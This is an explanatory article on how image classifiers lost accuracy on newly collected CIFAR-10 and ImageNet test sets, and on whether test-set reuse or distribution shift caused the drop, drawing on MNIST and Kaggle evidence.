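# Accuracy drops of image classifiers on reproduced test sets and naturally occurring hard images

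## What does a test-set score promise?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph a label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "fire engine". Researchers compare classifiers by their accuracy on benchmarks, which are standard collections of labelled photographs. For about a decade, two of the most widely used benchmarks were CIFAR-10, published in 2009, and ImageNet, whose standard version dates from 2012. Between 2018 and 2020, several research groups tested classifiers on new, unaltered photographs. Accuracy fell by only 3 percentage points for the best classifier on one new test set, and by about 90 points on another. To judge these drops, we need to know what a test score guarantees.

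### Training, testing and accuracy

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers for the strength of red, green and blue. A classifier uses these numbers to compute a score for every class on its list, and its answer is the class with the highest score. The formula for the scores contains adjustable numbers called parameters. The neural network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012 had 60 million of them. In training, an algorithm goes through a large set of labelled photographs, the training set, and gradually adjusts the parameters so that the correct class scores higher.

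A program with that many parameters can fit its training photographs almost perfectly, so its accuracy on them is a poor measure of how well it classifies new ones. Researchers therefore hold back another set of labelled photographs, the test set, which the training algorithm doesn't use, and count how many of these the classifier gets right. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the classifier's first choice is the labelled class. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the labelled class is among its five best guesses. With ten classes, random guessing gives a top-1 accuracy of 10%. With a thousand classes, it gives a top-1 accuracy of 0.1% and a top-5 accuracy of 0.5%. "Accuracy" alone usually means top-1 accuracy.

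### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, described the ImageNet competition that they ran. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, later studied both benchmarks. Between them they give these figures:

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (2012 competition) |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 10 | 1,000 |
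| Training images | 50,000 | 1,281,167 |
| Validation images | no separate set | 50,000 |
| Test images | 10,000 | 100,000, labels withheld |
| Usual image size | 32 × 32 pixels | about 500 × 400 pixels |
| Labellers | paid students | paid crowd workers |

CIFAR-10 first appeared in Krizhevsky's *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (2009), a technical report from the University of Toronto. Its images came from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures whose makers had entered about 75,000 English nouns into several web search engines. Many of the pictures had little or nothing to do with the noun. The CIFAR-10 researchers chose ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck) and listed the nouns that fall under each, such as "Chihuahua" under dog. They paid students to pick out the pictures that really showed the class, checked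 the students' choices and removed near-duplicates.

The resulting classes are odder than their names suggest. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) traced the images back to their search terms and found that the most common term in the "airplane" class was "stealth bomber". Tiny Images has been retracted because images gathered from the web may contain sensitive information, according to the UC Irvine ML Repository's *CIFAR-10* page.

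The full ImageNet database has more than 14 million photographs in almost 22,000 classes, which come from WordNet, a lexical database that groups English words by meaning. Starting in 2010, ImageNet's makers ran a yearly competition on a subset with 1,000 classes, and a "model trained on ImageNet" is nearly always a model trained on the 2012 edition of that subset. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that this usage causes some confusion because the subset differs significantly from the full database. The subset has many fine-grained classes, including 120 breeds of dog.

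To fill the classes, the ImageNet team searched for WordNet's synonyms for each one, in several languages, on image search engines, including that of the photo-sharing site Flickr. The team then hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker saw a batch of candidate pictures with the definition of one class and marked those that contained the object. Several workers judged each picture, and the team kept it only if a convincing majority had marked it. The team set the size of that majority separately for each class, because people agree more readily on whether a picture shows a cat than on whether it shows a Burmese cat. ImageNet therefore contains only photographs whose content several people could agree on, so its cat pictures are a narrower set than photographs of cats in general.

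Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five wrong labels, so 99.7% were correct. They counted a label as correct if the labelled object was in the picture. A photograph labelled "strawberry" may also show an apple, and under top-1 scoring a classifier that answers "apple" is marked wrong even though that is not a real mistake. The organisers introduced top-5 scoring for this reason. From 2012 they used only top-5 scoring, because they had found that both methods ranked the competitors in the same order.

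Researchers use a validation set to try out models during development and a test set for the final evaluation. The ImageNet organisers never published the labels of the 2012 test images, so teams had to send their predictions to a server that accepted only a limited number of requests. The validation labels were public, and anyone could compute a validation score as often as they liked. Most papers report accuracy on the validation set, so their ImageNet scores come from images that the researchers could consult at every stage of their work. Recht and colleagues use "validation set" and "test set" interchangeably for ImageNet.

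### From a score to an estimate

A classifier's score on 10,000 labelled photographs matters mainly as an estimate of how often it will be right on photographs that no one has labelled yet, much as a poll of a thousand voters is used to estimate the views of the whole electorate.

The standard way to make this exact is to suppose that there is a probability distribution *D* over pairs of a photograph *x* and its correct label *y*. If *f* is the classifier, its true accuracy is the probability that *f* gives the right label to a random pair from *D*. Its test accuracy is the same quantity in a finite sample *T* of *n* pairs:

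acc(*D*) = probability that *f*(*x*) = *y*, for a random pair (*x*, *y*) from *D*

acc(*T*) = (number of pairs in *T* with *f*(*x*) = *y*) / *n*

Suppose that the pairs in *T* are independent draws from *D* and that *f* was chosen without using *T*. Then acc(*T*) differs from acc(*D*) only by chance. For a true accuracy *a*, the standard error of the test accuracy is the square root of *a*(1 − *a*)/*n*. It is largest at *a* = 50%, where it is half a percentage point for 10,000 images. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side, so a score on 10,000 images is usually accurate to within one point. The margin shrinks at higher accuracies, to about 0.6 points at 90% and 0.3 points at 97%. With only 2,000 images and a score of 90%, the interval runs from 88.6% to 91.3%. Recht and colleagues calculated that even a 99.99% confidence interval extends at most two points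 either way on 10,000 images, so chance alone cannot plausibly explain a drop of ten points on a test set of that size.

That margin of error accounts only for chance in which images were drawn for the test set. It doesn't account for the classifier's makers having already used the test images, or for future photographs coming from somewhere other than *D*.

### Test-set reuse and distribution shift

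Test-set reuse means choosing or tuning models by repeatedly checking their scores on the same test set. Suppose a laboratory tries fifty settings of a model and publishes the one with the highest test score. That setting scored highest partly because it was good and partly because it happened to fit those particular images, an advantage that will not carry over to others. The resulting inflation of the score is called adaptive overfitting. It can happen without bad faith, and it can build up across a field when each paper starts from the design that did best in earlier papers.

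Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the data used to train or first test a model and the data it is used on now. The photographs in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet date largely from the late 2000s, and mobile phones have changed a good deal since. Even within ImageNet, the training photographs came from several search engines, while almost all the validation photographs came from Flickr.

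The two troubles look alike from outside, since both show up as a lower score on new images. Recht and colleagues separated them on paper. Let *T′* be a new test set, drawn from a distribution *D′* that may differ a little from *D*. In terms of accuracy, their decomposition of the drop reads:

acc(*T*) − acc(*T′*) = (acc(*T*) − acc(*D*)) + (acc(*D*) − acc(*D′*)) + (acc(*D′*) − acc(*T′*))

They call the terms, from left to right, the adaptivity gap, the distribution gap and the generalization gap. Test-set reuse widens the adaptivity gap. A change in the kind of photograph produces the distribution gap. The generalization gap is sampling error, because nobody has yet tuned a model on the new images. The equation holds whatever the cause of the drop. But no one can observe acc(*D*) or acc(*D′*), so a single classifier's two scores cannot show which gap caused the drop.

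Adversarial examples are a separate problem. They are images that someone has deliberately perturbed, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a classifier give a wrong label. Such perturbations have to be finely tuned to work, and classifiers are far more robust to random changes to the pixels. The test sets of 2018 to 2020 consist of photographs that were unaltered apart from ordinary resizing and cropping.

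### Why both worries were live by 2018

CIFAR-10 was nine years old in 2018 and still widely used. At the 2017 edition of NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, only MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, appeared in more papers. CIFAR-10's images are small, so experiments took little compute and many groups could test variant after variant on the same 10,000 test images. Recht and colleagues wrote in 2018 that such reuse had become commonly accepted, both within and across papers, although it undermined the assumption that gave the scores their meaning.

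*Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) had already mentioned "creeping overfitting" as a major issue for popular competitions. It suggested either changing the dataset regularly or withholding the test labels and limiting the number of evaluations. The ImageNet organisers limited access to their test set, but most researchers reported results on the validation set, which had no such protection.

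Meanwhile, researchers had begun to draw large conclusions from the scores. In 2014 Russakovsky and colleagues measured how well a person does on ImageNet. One annotator practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images with up to five guesses each, and had a top-5 error rate of 5.1%. GoogLeNet, the network that won that year's classification contest, had an error rate of 6.8% on the same images. A second annotator, who practised on 100 images, had an error rate of 12.0% on a smaller sample of 258. In 2015 *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* was published with the subtitle "Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification".

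The 5.1% human error rate used in such comparisons came from a single well-practised person. Of that person's errors, 37% were confusions between fine categories such as breeds of dog, and a further 24% arose because the annotator did not realise that the right class was on the list. A classifier that beats 5.1% therefore does so partly by remembering a thousand categories better than one person did. The result is also measured on photographs from the competition's own pool, and carries over to other photographs only if the test score predicts accuracy on them.

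Older evidence suggested that a test-set score might not carry over to other images. Torralba and Efros trained a simple classifier to guess which of twelve well-known datasets an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% by chance. When they used only cropped images of cars from five datasets, it was right 61% of the time, against 20% by chance. Each dataset had its own recognisable look, even though most of their makers had tried to sample the visual world as broadly as they could.

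They then trained programs to recognise cars and people, each on one of six datasets, and tested every program on all six. They measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when a program ranks pictures that contain the object above pictures that do not. For deciding whether a picture contains a car, the mean was 53.4 when training and test images came from the same dataset and 27.5 when they came from different ones. The drop varied widely. Programs trained on Caltech-101, an early collection of objects mined from the web, fell from 96.9 to 26.7. Those trained on ImageNet fell from 57.4 to 34.4, and those trained on PASCAL VOC, the dataset of an earlier recognition competition, fell only from 35.2 to 32.6.

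In a few cases performance rose. A program that learned to recognise people from ImageNet scored 20.7 on ImageNet but averaged 33.9 on the other datasets, because two of them were much easier. A change of score between datasets thus depends on both how far the new pictures differ from the training pictures and how hard the new pictures are. Torralba and Efros also argued that the algorithms were not entirely to blame. If every "car" in a dataset is a racing car seen from behind, they argued, no reasonable program could learn from it that a family saloon seen from the side is also a car.

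The year after that paper appeared, *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias* (Khosla, Zhou and colleagues, 2012) called such bias well known among computer-vision researchers. But the 2011 experiment left questions open about the classifiers of 2018. It used hand-designed image features, which deep neural networks had since displaced. Its six datasets came from different teams with different aims, so some drop in performance was to be expected. And because it used only existing collections, it could not show whether years of tuning had inflated the scores on any of them. A sharper test would take new photographs from the same source as the old ones, select them by the same rules, and run the published classifiers on them unchanged. Recht and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 in 2018.

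## How far did accuracy fall on re-made CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets?

In June 2018 Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs, Ludwig Schmidt and Vaishaal Shankar published a test of 30 CIFAR-10 classifiers on about 2,000 images that had not been used to train or design them. They built this new test set, CIFAR-10.1, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. In 2019 they extended the experiment to ImageNet with a new set of 10,000 images, ImageNetV2. Every classifier they tried scored lower on the new images than on the old ones.

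### Making CIFAR-10.1

CIFAR-10 suited the experiment because its makers had left some Tiny Images pictures unused for every search term they used. Recht and colleagues could take new pictures filed under the same terms.

To copy the mix of search terms behind CIFAR-10, they listed the 25 most common for each class. These 250 terms account for more than 95% of CIFAR-10. They left out the rarer terms to avoid accidentally making the new set harder. The mix matters because a single class can cover very different pictures. In the truck class, for example, pictures filed under "fire truck" are mostly red and look little like those of dump trucks. The proportions in the finished set closely match the original. Pictures filed under "tabby cat" make up 1.78% of both the old test set and the new one.

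Two of the researchers, called Author A and Author B in the paper, then repeated the original labelling process. Author A took the role of the paid students who had chosen the CIFAR-10 pictures. For each term, Author A looked through the existing CIFAR-10 pictures, then followed the original instruction sheet to choose new ones from what remained in Tiny Images. This produced about 9,000 candidates. Author B took the role of the researchers who had checked the students' work, and removed pictures that were unclear or broke the rules. When this left too few pictures for a term, Author A chose more. Author A had to examine every remaining picture only for "alley cat", which supplies less than 0.3% of CIFAR-10. For nearly all terms, then, the researchers did not have to rely on pictures the first labellers had rejected.

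They drew a random sample from the pictures that passed, with the same mix of terms as CIFAR-10. They also removed near-duplicates within the new set and between it and CIFAR-10, checking the ten most similar pictures to each new one by eye, because a classifier can get a picture right from memory if it was trained on an almost identical one. They ran no classifier on the new pictures until the set was complete.

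They aimed for 2,000 pictures because that was enough to detect a drop much larger than one point, and because a larger set would have led them to include more doubtful pictures. The data page, *CIFAR-10.1*, lists two versions. The main results use v4, which has 2,021 pictures and slightly too few ships (8% instead of 10%). The other, v6, has the same number of pictures in every class.

### Making ImageNetV2

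ImageNet had no comparable pool of unused pictures, so Recht and colleagues had to collect new ones from the web. They imitated the validation set rather than the training set or the official test set because the validation images came almost entirely from Flickr, their labels were public, and their heavy use had left them the most exposed to overfitting.

They searched Flickr for each of WordNet's synonyms for a class, as ImageNet's makers had done. They used photographs from the year that began on 11 July 2012, the day after the final release of the 2012 competition data. Searching the same years as the original would have avoided any change in what people photograph, but ImageNet might already have taken most of the good pictures from those years, and near-duplicates of its images might have slipped in. For classes with too few good pictures they widened the search, for instance by adding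 a second year or translating the search term. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's "relevance" ranking might use a classifier trained on ImageNet and so favour pictures that such classifiers find easy. In total they gathered 208,145 candidate images.

Next they had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk tick the images that showed a given class, as the ImageNet team had done. Each grid held 48 images and came with a link to the class's Wikipedia page. They told workers to tick an image even if it was cluttered or the object was partly hidden, but to leave out drawings and paintings. At least ten workers judged each grid. They also hid at least six images from the original validation set in every grid, to see how often the same workers ticked the old images. They needed this comparison because they could not re-hire the workers of 2010 to 2012, and the ImageNet papers do not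 give the majority that the original team had required for each class.

An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who tick it as belonging to its class. For each class, the researchers drew ten new images whose selection frequencies were distributed like those of the old validation images in that class. They called this version MatchedFrequency, and "ImageNetV2" refers to it from here on. Models scored much higher on two other versions, which the researchers drew from the same candidates by different rules.

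Finally, the four researchers checked all 10,000 images themselves, viewing the ten new images for each class next to ten old ones. They replaced wrong images, near-duplicates and images that looked unlike the old set, then checked again, for 33 rounds in all. In one round they noticed that about half the new "great white shark" images showed museum models or statues. The old set had fewer of these, so they replaced some of the new ones with photos of live sharks.

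This hand-picking could have biased the set, so the researchers saved every intermediate version and, once the set was final, measured the accuracy of a ResNet, a common type of neural network, on each one. Accuracy rose by about four points between the first version and the last. The hand-picking had made the set easier, so it could not have caused the drop.

### The drops

By 2019 the researchers had tested 34 models on CIFAR-10.1 and 67 on ImageNetV2. They used published code for the neural networks and, wherever possible, networks that other people had already trained. These are the top-1 accuracies of some of them, in per cent, with the drop in percentage points:

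| Benchmark | Model | Old test set | New test set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment (best) | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (weakest) | 83.3 | 67.9 | 15.4 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet (best) | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
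| ImageNet | MobileNet | 71.0 | 57.4 | 13.6 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors (strongest) | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 |

AlexNet is the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. The number in a ResNet's name is its number of layers. Random features and Fisher vectors are techniques from before the rise of deep networks. The researchers included them to see whether older methods followed the same pattern.

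On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points, with the smallest drops among the strongest models. On ImageNet, Recht and colleagues give a range of 11 to 14 points, which fits the 64 neural networks, whose drops were between 10.3 and 13.6 points. The three Fisher-vector models dropped by 6.2, 9.1 and 11.0 points, but their original accuracy was lower. The weakest fell from 21.2% to 15.0%, losing 29% of its correct answers, compared with 14% for ResNet-152. The Fisher-vector figures are also only a rough baseline, since the researchers wrote their own version of the method and its top-5 accuracy was 17 points below the published result.

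Drops in percentage points also understate the change for the most accurate models. The best CIFAR-10 model had the smallest drop in the table, but its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% on the old test set to 4.5% on the new one. ResNet-152's error rate on ImageNet rose by about half, from 21.7% to 33.0%.

### The comparison with five years of progress

According to Recht and colleagues, the loss on ImageNet amounts to about five years of progress. The best model of 2018 had a top-5 accuracy of 96% on the old validation set and 90% on ImageNetV2. The best entries in the ImageNet competition had reached 89% in 2013 and 93% in 2014, so the 2018 model did about as well on new photographs as the best 2013 entry had done on the old ones.

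PNASNet's top-1 accuracy on ImageNetV2 is 72.2%, nearly the same as the 72.4% that VGG-19, a network published in 2014, scores on the original ImageNet validation set.

Progress between 2012 and 2018 was at least as large on the new photographs as on the old ones. PNASNet was 26.4 points ahead of AlexNet on the old test set and 28.2 points ahead on ImageNetV2. The five-year comparison doesn't show that this progress was an illusion, because it sets a new model's score on new images beside an old model's score on old images, and the old models lost accuracy on the new images too. The old benchmark did overstate the absolute level of accuracy, at least for photographs like those in ImageNetV2.

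### Rankings and linear fits

The models' ranking hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, 13 of the 34 models kept the same rank, and none moved more than four places. On ImageNet, 32 of the 67 kept their rank, and the largest move was five places. Most of the changes were between models with nearly equal scores on the old set. For example, the four best ImageNet models were within 0.4 points of each other on the old set and within about 0.1 on the new one. NASNet rose from fourth to first, but its lead was too small to be meaningful. A researcher who used the old test set to choose between two clearly different models would nearly always have chosen the better one.

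The relationship is tighter than a similar ranking would require. If one plots each model's new accuracy against its old accuracy, the points lie close to a straight line. Recht and colleagues fitted these two, in per cent:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet (top-1): new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

ResNet-152 had an accuracy of 78.3% on the original ImageNet test set, so the ImageNet line predicts 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7% on the new one. Its measured accuracy was 67.0%. For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, the predicted accuracy is 85.3% and the measured accuracy was 85.2%. The researchers' 95% confidence intervals for the slope are 1.63 to 1.76 for CIFAR-10 and 1.07 to 1.19 for ImageNet. Their 2018 paper, which covered fewer models, gave a CIFAR-10 slope of 1.62.

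Both slopes are above 1, so a lead on the old test set grew on the new one. The simplest kind of overfitting would have shrunk it. On CIFAR-10, a one-point lead became about 1.7 points, so the strongest models lost the least. The fitted drop is 72.7 − 0.69 × old accuracy, or 14.7 points for a model at 84% and 5.8 points for one at 97%. On ImageNet, the slope is close to 1, so the drop is nearly constant, at 12.5 points for a model at 70% and 11.4 points for one at 80%.

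A technique could look more useful on the new test set than on the old one. Cutout, for example, is a training method that blanks out a square in each training picture. When Recht and colleagues compared two versions of one strong CIFAR-10 network, Cutout added only 0.12 points on the old test set, which one might have dismissed as noise, but about 1.5 points on the new one. For a second network, the gains were about 1 point and 2.2 points.

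The lines describe the models that the researchers tested and should not be extrapolated far beyond them. For a classifier with 100% accuracy on the old ImageNet set, the formula predicts 90.8% on the new one, although a truly perfect classifier should do well on both. The formula also fails at low accuracies. It predicts about 3% on ImageNetV2 for the weakest Fisher-vector model, which scored 15%. The best CIFAR-10 model scored about two points above its line's prediction of 93.6%. The researchers had to rescale the accuracies to fit all 67 ImageNet models with one line.

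One CIFAR-10 model had been trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images with small pixel changes meant to fool a classifier. Its accuracies on the original and new test sets lay almost exactly on the line through the other models, so this resistance gave it no extra protection on ordinary new images.

### Explanations that the researchers tested

Because they had copied the original procedure so carefully, Recht and colleagues looked for a simple explanation for the large drop in accuracy. They ran most of their checks on CIFAR-10, where retraining a model takes little compute.

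Chance cannot account for a drop of eight points, because the margin of error on about 2,000 images is little more than one point either way.

While removing near-duplicates, the researchers found that many pictures in the old CIFAR-10 test set closely resembled a training picture, by their count about 800 of 10,000, or 8%. Most classifiers got between 99% and 100% of these right, which slightly inflates the old score. If a model has 93% accuracy overall, 100% on the near-duplicates and *a* on the rest, then 93 = 0.92 × *a* + 0.08 × 100, so *a* is 92.4%. Duplicates therefore account for 0.6 points of a drop of eight or more. Barz and Denzler, who published a cleaned version of the test set in 2020, put the share of duplicates at only 3.25%, which would explain about 0.2 points by the same arithmetic.

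One version of CIFAR-10.1 had too few ships. On the version with equal classes, the weaker models scored around 0.3 points higher, but the best model's accuracy drop did not change.

Changing the training settings of a VGG-type network recovered very little of the accuracy it lost on the new test set. Designers choose some settings by hand, such as how large a step the training algorithm takes each time it adjusts the parameters, and they might have picked settings that happened to suit the old test pictures. The researchers tried seven step sizes, five strengths of dropout (which switches off parts of the network at random during training) and five strengths of a penalty on large parameters. The best combination raised accuracy on the new pictures only from 85.3% to 85.8%, even though the researchers selected it for its accuracy on those same pictures.

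If the new pictures were of a different kind, a model might do better after training on some of them. The researchers added about half of CIFAR-10.1, 1,010 pictures, to the 50,000 training pictures, retrained the VGG network and tested it on the other half. In two attempts with different halves, it scored 85.1% and 85.4%, against 84.9% without the extra pictures. They concluded that either the new pictures did not differ much from the old or the model could not learn the difference. This is weaker evidence than the re-tuning, because the added pictures made up only 2% of the training set and a gain of one or two points on 1,011 test pictures would have been hard to tell from chance. In *CIFAR 10.2*, Lu, Nott and colleagues later released another re-made dataset, with 10,000 training and 2,000 test pictures, which allows the same experiment on a larger scale.

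The researchers also trained networks to tell whether a picture came from the old CIFAR-10 test set or the new one, using 3,200 pictures for training and 800 for testing. The best network was right 53.1% of the time, and the margin of error includes the 50% expected from guessing. By contrast, in a 2011 experiment by Torralba and Efros, a classifier could often name the dataset a picture came from. The two CIFAR-10 test sets had no such obvious differences, but a network trained on only 3,200 pictures may miss subtle ones that are large enough to lower another network's accuracy by several points.

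The original CIFAR-10 test set might have been unusually easy by chance. Recht and colleagues checked this with cross-validation. They divided the training set into five parts of 10,000 pictures and tested on each part in turn, after training on the other four parts and the original test set. A strong network that scored 97.1% on the original test set scored between 97.2% and 97.4% on the five parts, and 93.0% on CIFAR-10.1.

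They repeated this on ImageNet with ResNet-50. They took five groups of 50,000 images from the training set, held back one group at a time, and trained on the remaining images plus the original validation set. Top-5 accuracy was between 92.55% and 92.62% on the five groups, compared with 92.5% on the original validation set and 84.7% on ImageNetV2. The original validation images were therefore no easier than other ImageNet images, even though researchers had been testing models on them for years. But cross-validation only reshuffles the old collection, so it could not have predicted the drop of about eight points on newly collected images.

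## Had years of reusing the same test sets caused overfitting?

Recht and colleagues divided the drop in accuracy into three gaps. The generalization gap is far too small to matter here. The adaptivity gap comes from reusing the old test set, and the distribution gap comes from a change in the photographs. One classifier's scores on the old and new test sets cannot separate these last two gaps, but researchers made progress by comparing many classifiers of different ages and by looking for unused test data from an original collection.

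### How much harm reuse can do in theory

Reuse does little harm if researchers choose their models before they see any scores. If a laboratory fixes *k* models in advance and scores them all on the same *n* test images, the largest gap between a model's score and its true accuracy grows only in proportion to √(log *k* / *n*). For 1,000 models and the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set, this comes to about 1.2 percentage points.

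*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives a more exact calculation for models with a true accuracy of 75.6%, the average of 66 well-known ImageNet models. The standard error of such a model's score on 50,000 images is 0.19 points. An error of a point or more is over five standard errors and happens about once in five million tries. A laboratory could test 257,397 such models and have a 95% chance that every score was within a point of the model's true accuracy.

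Researchers usually look at the score of one model before they design the next, and statisticians call such choices adaptive. In the worst case, adaptive choices can inflate a score by on the order of √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of models and *n* is the number of test images. For 1,000 models and 50,000 images, that is 14 percentage points, which is as large as the drops on ImageNetV2. The figure is only a rough guide because the formula leaves out a constant factor.

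Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, analysed how someone could deliberately overfit a reused test set. Suppose an attacker submits 1,000 lists of random answers to a test with two classes and learns the score of each list. By luck, some lists score slightly above 50%. The attacker keeps those lists and, for each image, takes the answer that most of them give. The combined list scores clearly above 50% on this test set, but the attacker has learned nothing about classifying images and would do no better than chance on new ones. Mania and colleagues point out that this strategy resembles selectively combining several models, which researchers do in good faith.

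The ImageNet validation set had been used heavily by 2019. Feldman and colleagues counted hundreds of published results on it and thought tuning had probably added thousands more evaluations. If each evaluation had caused as much overfitting as the theory allows, the scores would have meant very little. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) describes a "lingering suspicion" at the time that deep learning had overfitted to ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and even the test sets of public competitions.

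### The argument from the slopes

Recht and colleagues looked across many models for the pattern that overfitting should produce. Later models come from a longer history of tuning on the same test images, so their scores on the original test set should be the most inflated. In an extreme case, those scores would have kept rising after true accuracy stopped improving, and a plot of new scores against old ones would level off towards the right.

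The slopes of 1.69 on CIFAR-10 and 1.11 on ImageNet mean that the more accurate models, which were mostly the later ones, lost less accuracy on the new test sets. Overfitting from reusing the test sets would have made later models lose more. The CIFAR-10 result is the stronger evidence against overfitting, because researchers had probably tuned more on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, yet its slope was steeper.

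The slopes rule out overfitting as the source of most of the progress on these benchmarks, but there could still have been a small amount. PNASNet leads AlexNet by 26.4 points on the old test set and 28.2 on the new one. If one point of the old lead had come from tuning on the validation images, the slope would still be above 1, and nobody could detect the overfitting from the plot.

Recht and colleagues also conceded a larger gap in their argument. Tuning on a test set might inflate every model's score on that set by roughly the same number of points, however much tuning its makers did. Later models would then still be better than earlier ones, and the plot would look just as it does.

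A constant penalty from test-set reuse would be odd, though. AlexNet dates from 2012, the same year as the competition data, and its accuracy fell 12.5 points on ImageNetV2. PNASNet followed years of further work on the same images, and its accuracy fell 10.7 points. For reuse to explain both drops, AlexNet's designers would have had to overfit in 2012 at least as much as the whole field had by 2018.

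The cross-validation results are also evidence against overfitting. If reuse had inflated ResNet-50's validation score by ten points, its score on the held-back training images should have been much lower, but it was about the same. The comparison is imperfect because the training images came from a different mix of sources, which could have made them easier or harder.

The ideal check for overfitting would use a dataset whose creators had randomly split it into two test sets and kept one hidden for years. Recht and colleagues knew of no such hidden set for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, but within a year two groups had found close equivalents for other benchmarks.

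### The lost MNIST digits

The makers of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, prepared 60,000 test digits in 1994 but released only 10,000, possibly because computers of the time were too slow to handle the full set. The other 50,000 were then lost. Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed them in *Cold Case*.

The original scans survive in a larger collection from NIST, the American standards institute. Two paragraphs in the 1994 paper describe which scans went into MNIST but give little detail on how the makers cropped, shrank and centred them. Yadav and Bottou wrote a program that followed the description, then adjusted it, using only the MNIST training digits, until nearly every digit had a close match. As a check, they trained LeNet-5, an early neural network for reading digits, on MNIST. It misclassified 0.82% of the official test digits and 0.81% of their reconstructions, so the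 reconstruction had not made the digits harder.

They could then compare classifiers on the official 10,000 digits, which researchers had been using for 25 years, and on the 50,000 that nobody had used. These are error rates in per cent, for classifiers trained on the MNIST training set:

| Classifier | Official 10,000 digits | Recovered 50,000 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95 | 3.19 |
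| Network with one hidden layer | 1.61 | 2.02 |
| Support vector machine | 1.47 | 1.80 |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82 | 1.08 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| VGG-11 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Best model tested (combines three networks) | 0.24 | 0.32 |

Every classifier did slightly worse on the unused digits, by 0.1 to 0.4 points. The ranking hardly changed. Only ResNet-18 and VGG-11 swap places in the table, and the difference between them is well within the margin of error. Yadav and Bottou concluded that "testing set rot" exists but is far less severe than people had feared.

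The increases are less reassuring in relative terms. VGG-11's error rate rose by 43%, proportionally almost as much as ResNet-152's did on ImageNetV2. But VGG-11 got only 37 of the official digits wrong, and chance could change that count by about a dozen in either direction.

The nearest-neighbour result suggests that reuse does not fully explain the increases. This method labels a digit by finding the most similar training digits, and the main thing to tune is how many of them to use. That leaves very little room to overfit, yet its error rate also rose by 0.24 points. The official digits may therefore be slightly easier than the rest. They are not quite a random sample of the original 60,000, because nearly half of them are the neat handwriting of only 48 Census Bureau employees. All the classifiers were tested on the same digits, so an easy sample would lower all their error rates. This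 makes the consistent direction of the increases weaker evidence of overfitting than it seems.

### Kaggle competitions

Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, randomly splits every test set into a public part and a private part. Participants submit predictions for the whole test set without knowing which examples belong to which part. During the competition, they can submit repeatedly and see their scores on the public part on a leaderboard. Kaggle reveals the private scores only at the end and uses them to decide the winner. Because the split is random, the two parts follow the same distribution, so a model's public score minus its private score estimates the adaptivity gap without any distribution gap.

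In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. They focused mainly on the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In the four largest of these, which had between 5,859 and 35,247 submissions, public and private accuracy were nearly equal across all submissions.

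Since overfitting should be worst among the leaders, they then looked at the top 10% of submissions by public score. In two of the four competitions, public and private scores still agreed closely. In a contest to predict insurance purchases, the leaders' public scores were about one point too high. In a speech-recognition contest, private scores were higher than public scores.

In five of the 34 accuracy competitions, the public scores were clearly higher on average than the private scores, but none is a good example of overfitting through reuse. One had not split its data at random, and another had recordings from only seven people. The other three had a public or private test set of between 90 and 209 examples. Based on all 34 competitions, Roelofs and colleagues suggested 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum size for a test set that people will reuse.

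The researchers did find traces of overfitting with a more sensitive method. For each submission, they calculated how likely a gap of the observed size would be if the split were random and nobody had adapted to the public scores. Improbably large gaps were too common in most of the competitions they examined in detail. They were most common among the top submissions and least common among each team's first submission, as overfitting would produce. With more than 100,000 test examples, however, even a tiny gap is statistically detectable, and the calculation treats submissions as independent although many probably used the same software.

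The Kaggle evidence covers far more kinds of data and model than the two image benchmarks, but it is less informative about a benchmark that researchers have used for a decade. Each competition ends at a deadline, so teams cannot build on years of published winners on the same test set. The MNIST evidence partly addresses this, since that test set had been reused for 25 years. Neither the Kaggle study nor the MNIST study found an adaptivity gap close to the 11 to 14 points that networks lost on ImageNetV2, so the distribution gap is the more likely cause of most of that drop. Recht and colleagues had already called it their leading hypothesis.

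### ImageNot

Years of trial and error on ImageNet might also have favoured network designs that suit its particular pictures and classes. New ImageNet-style photographs would not reveal this kind of overfitting, because the same designs would suit them too.

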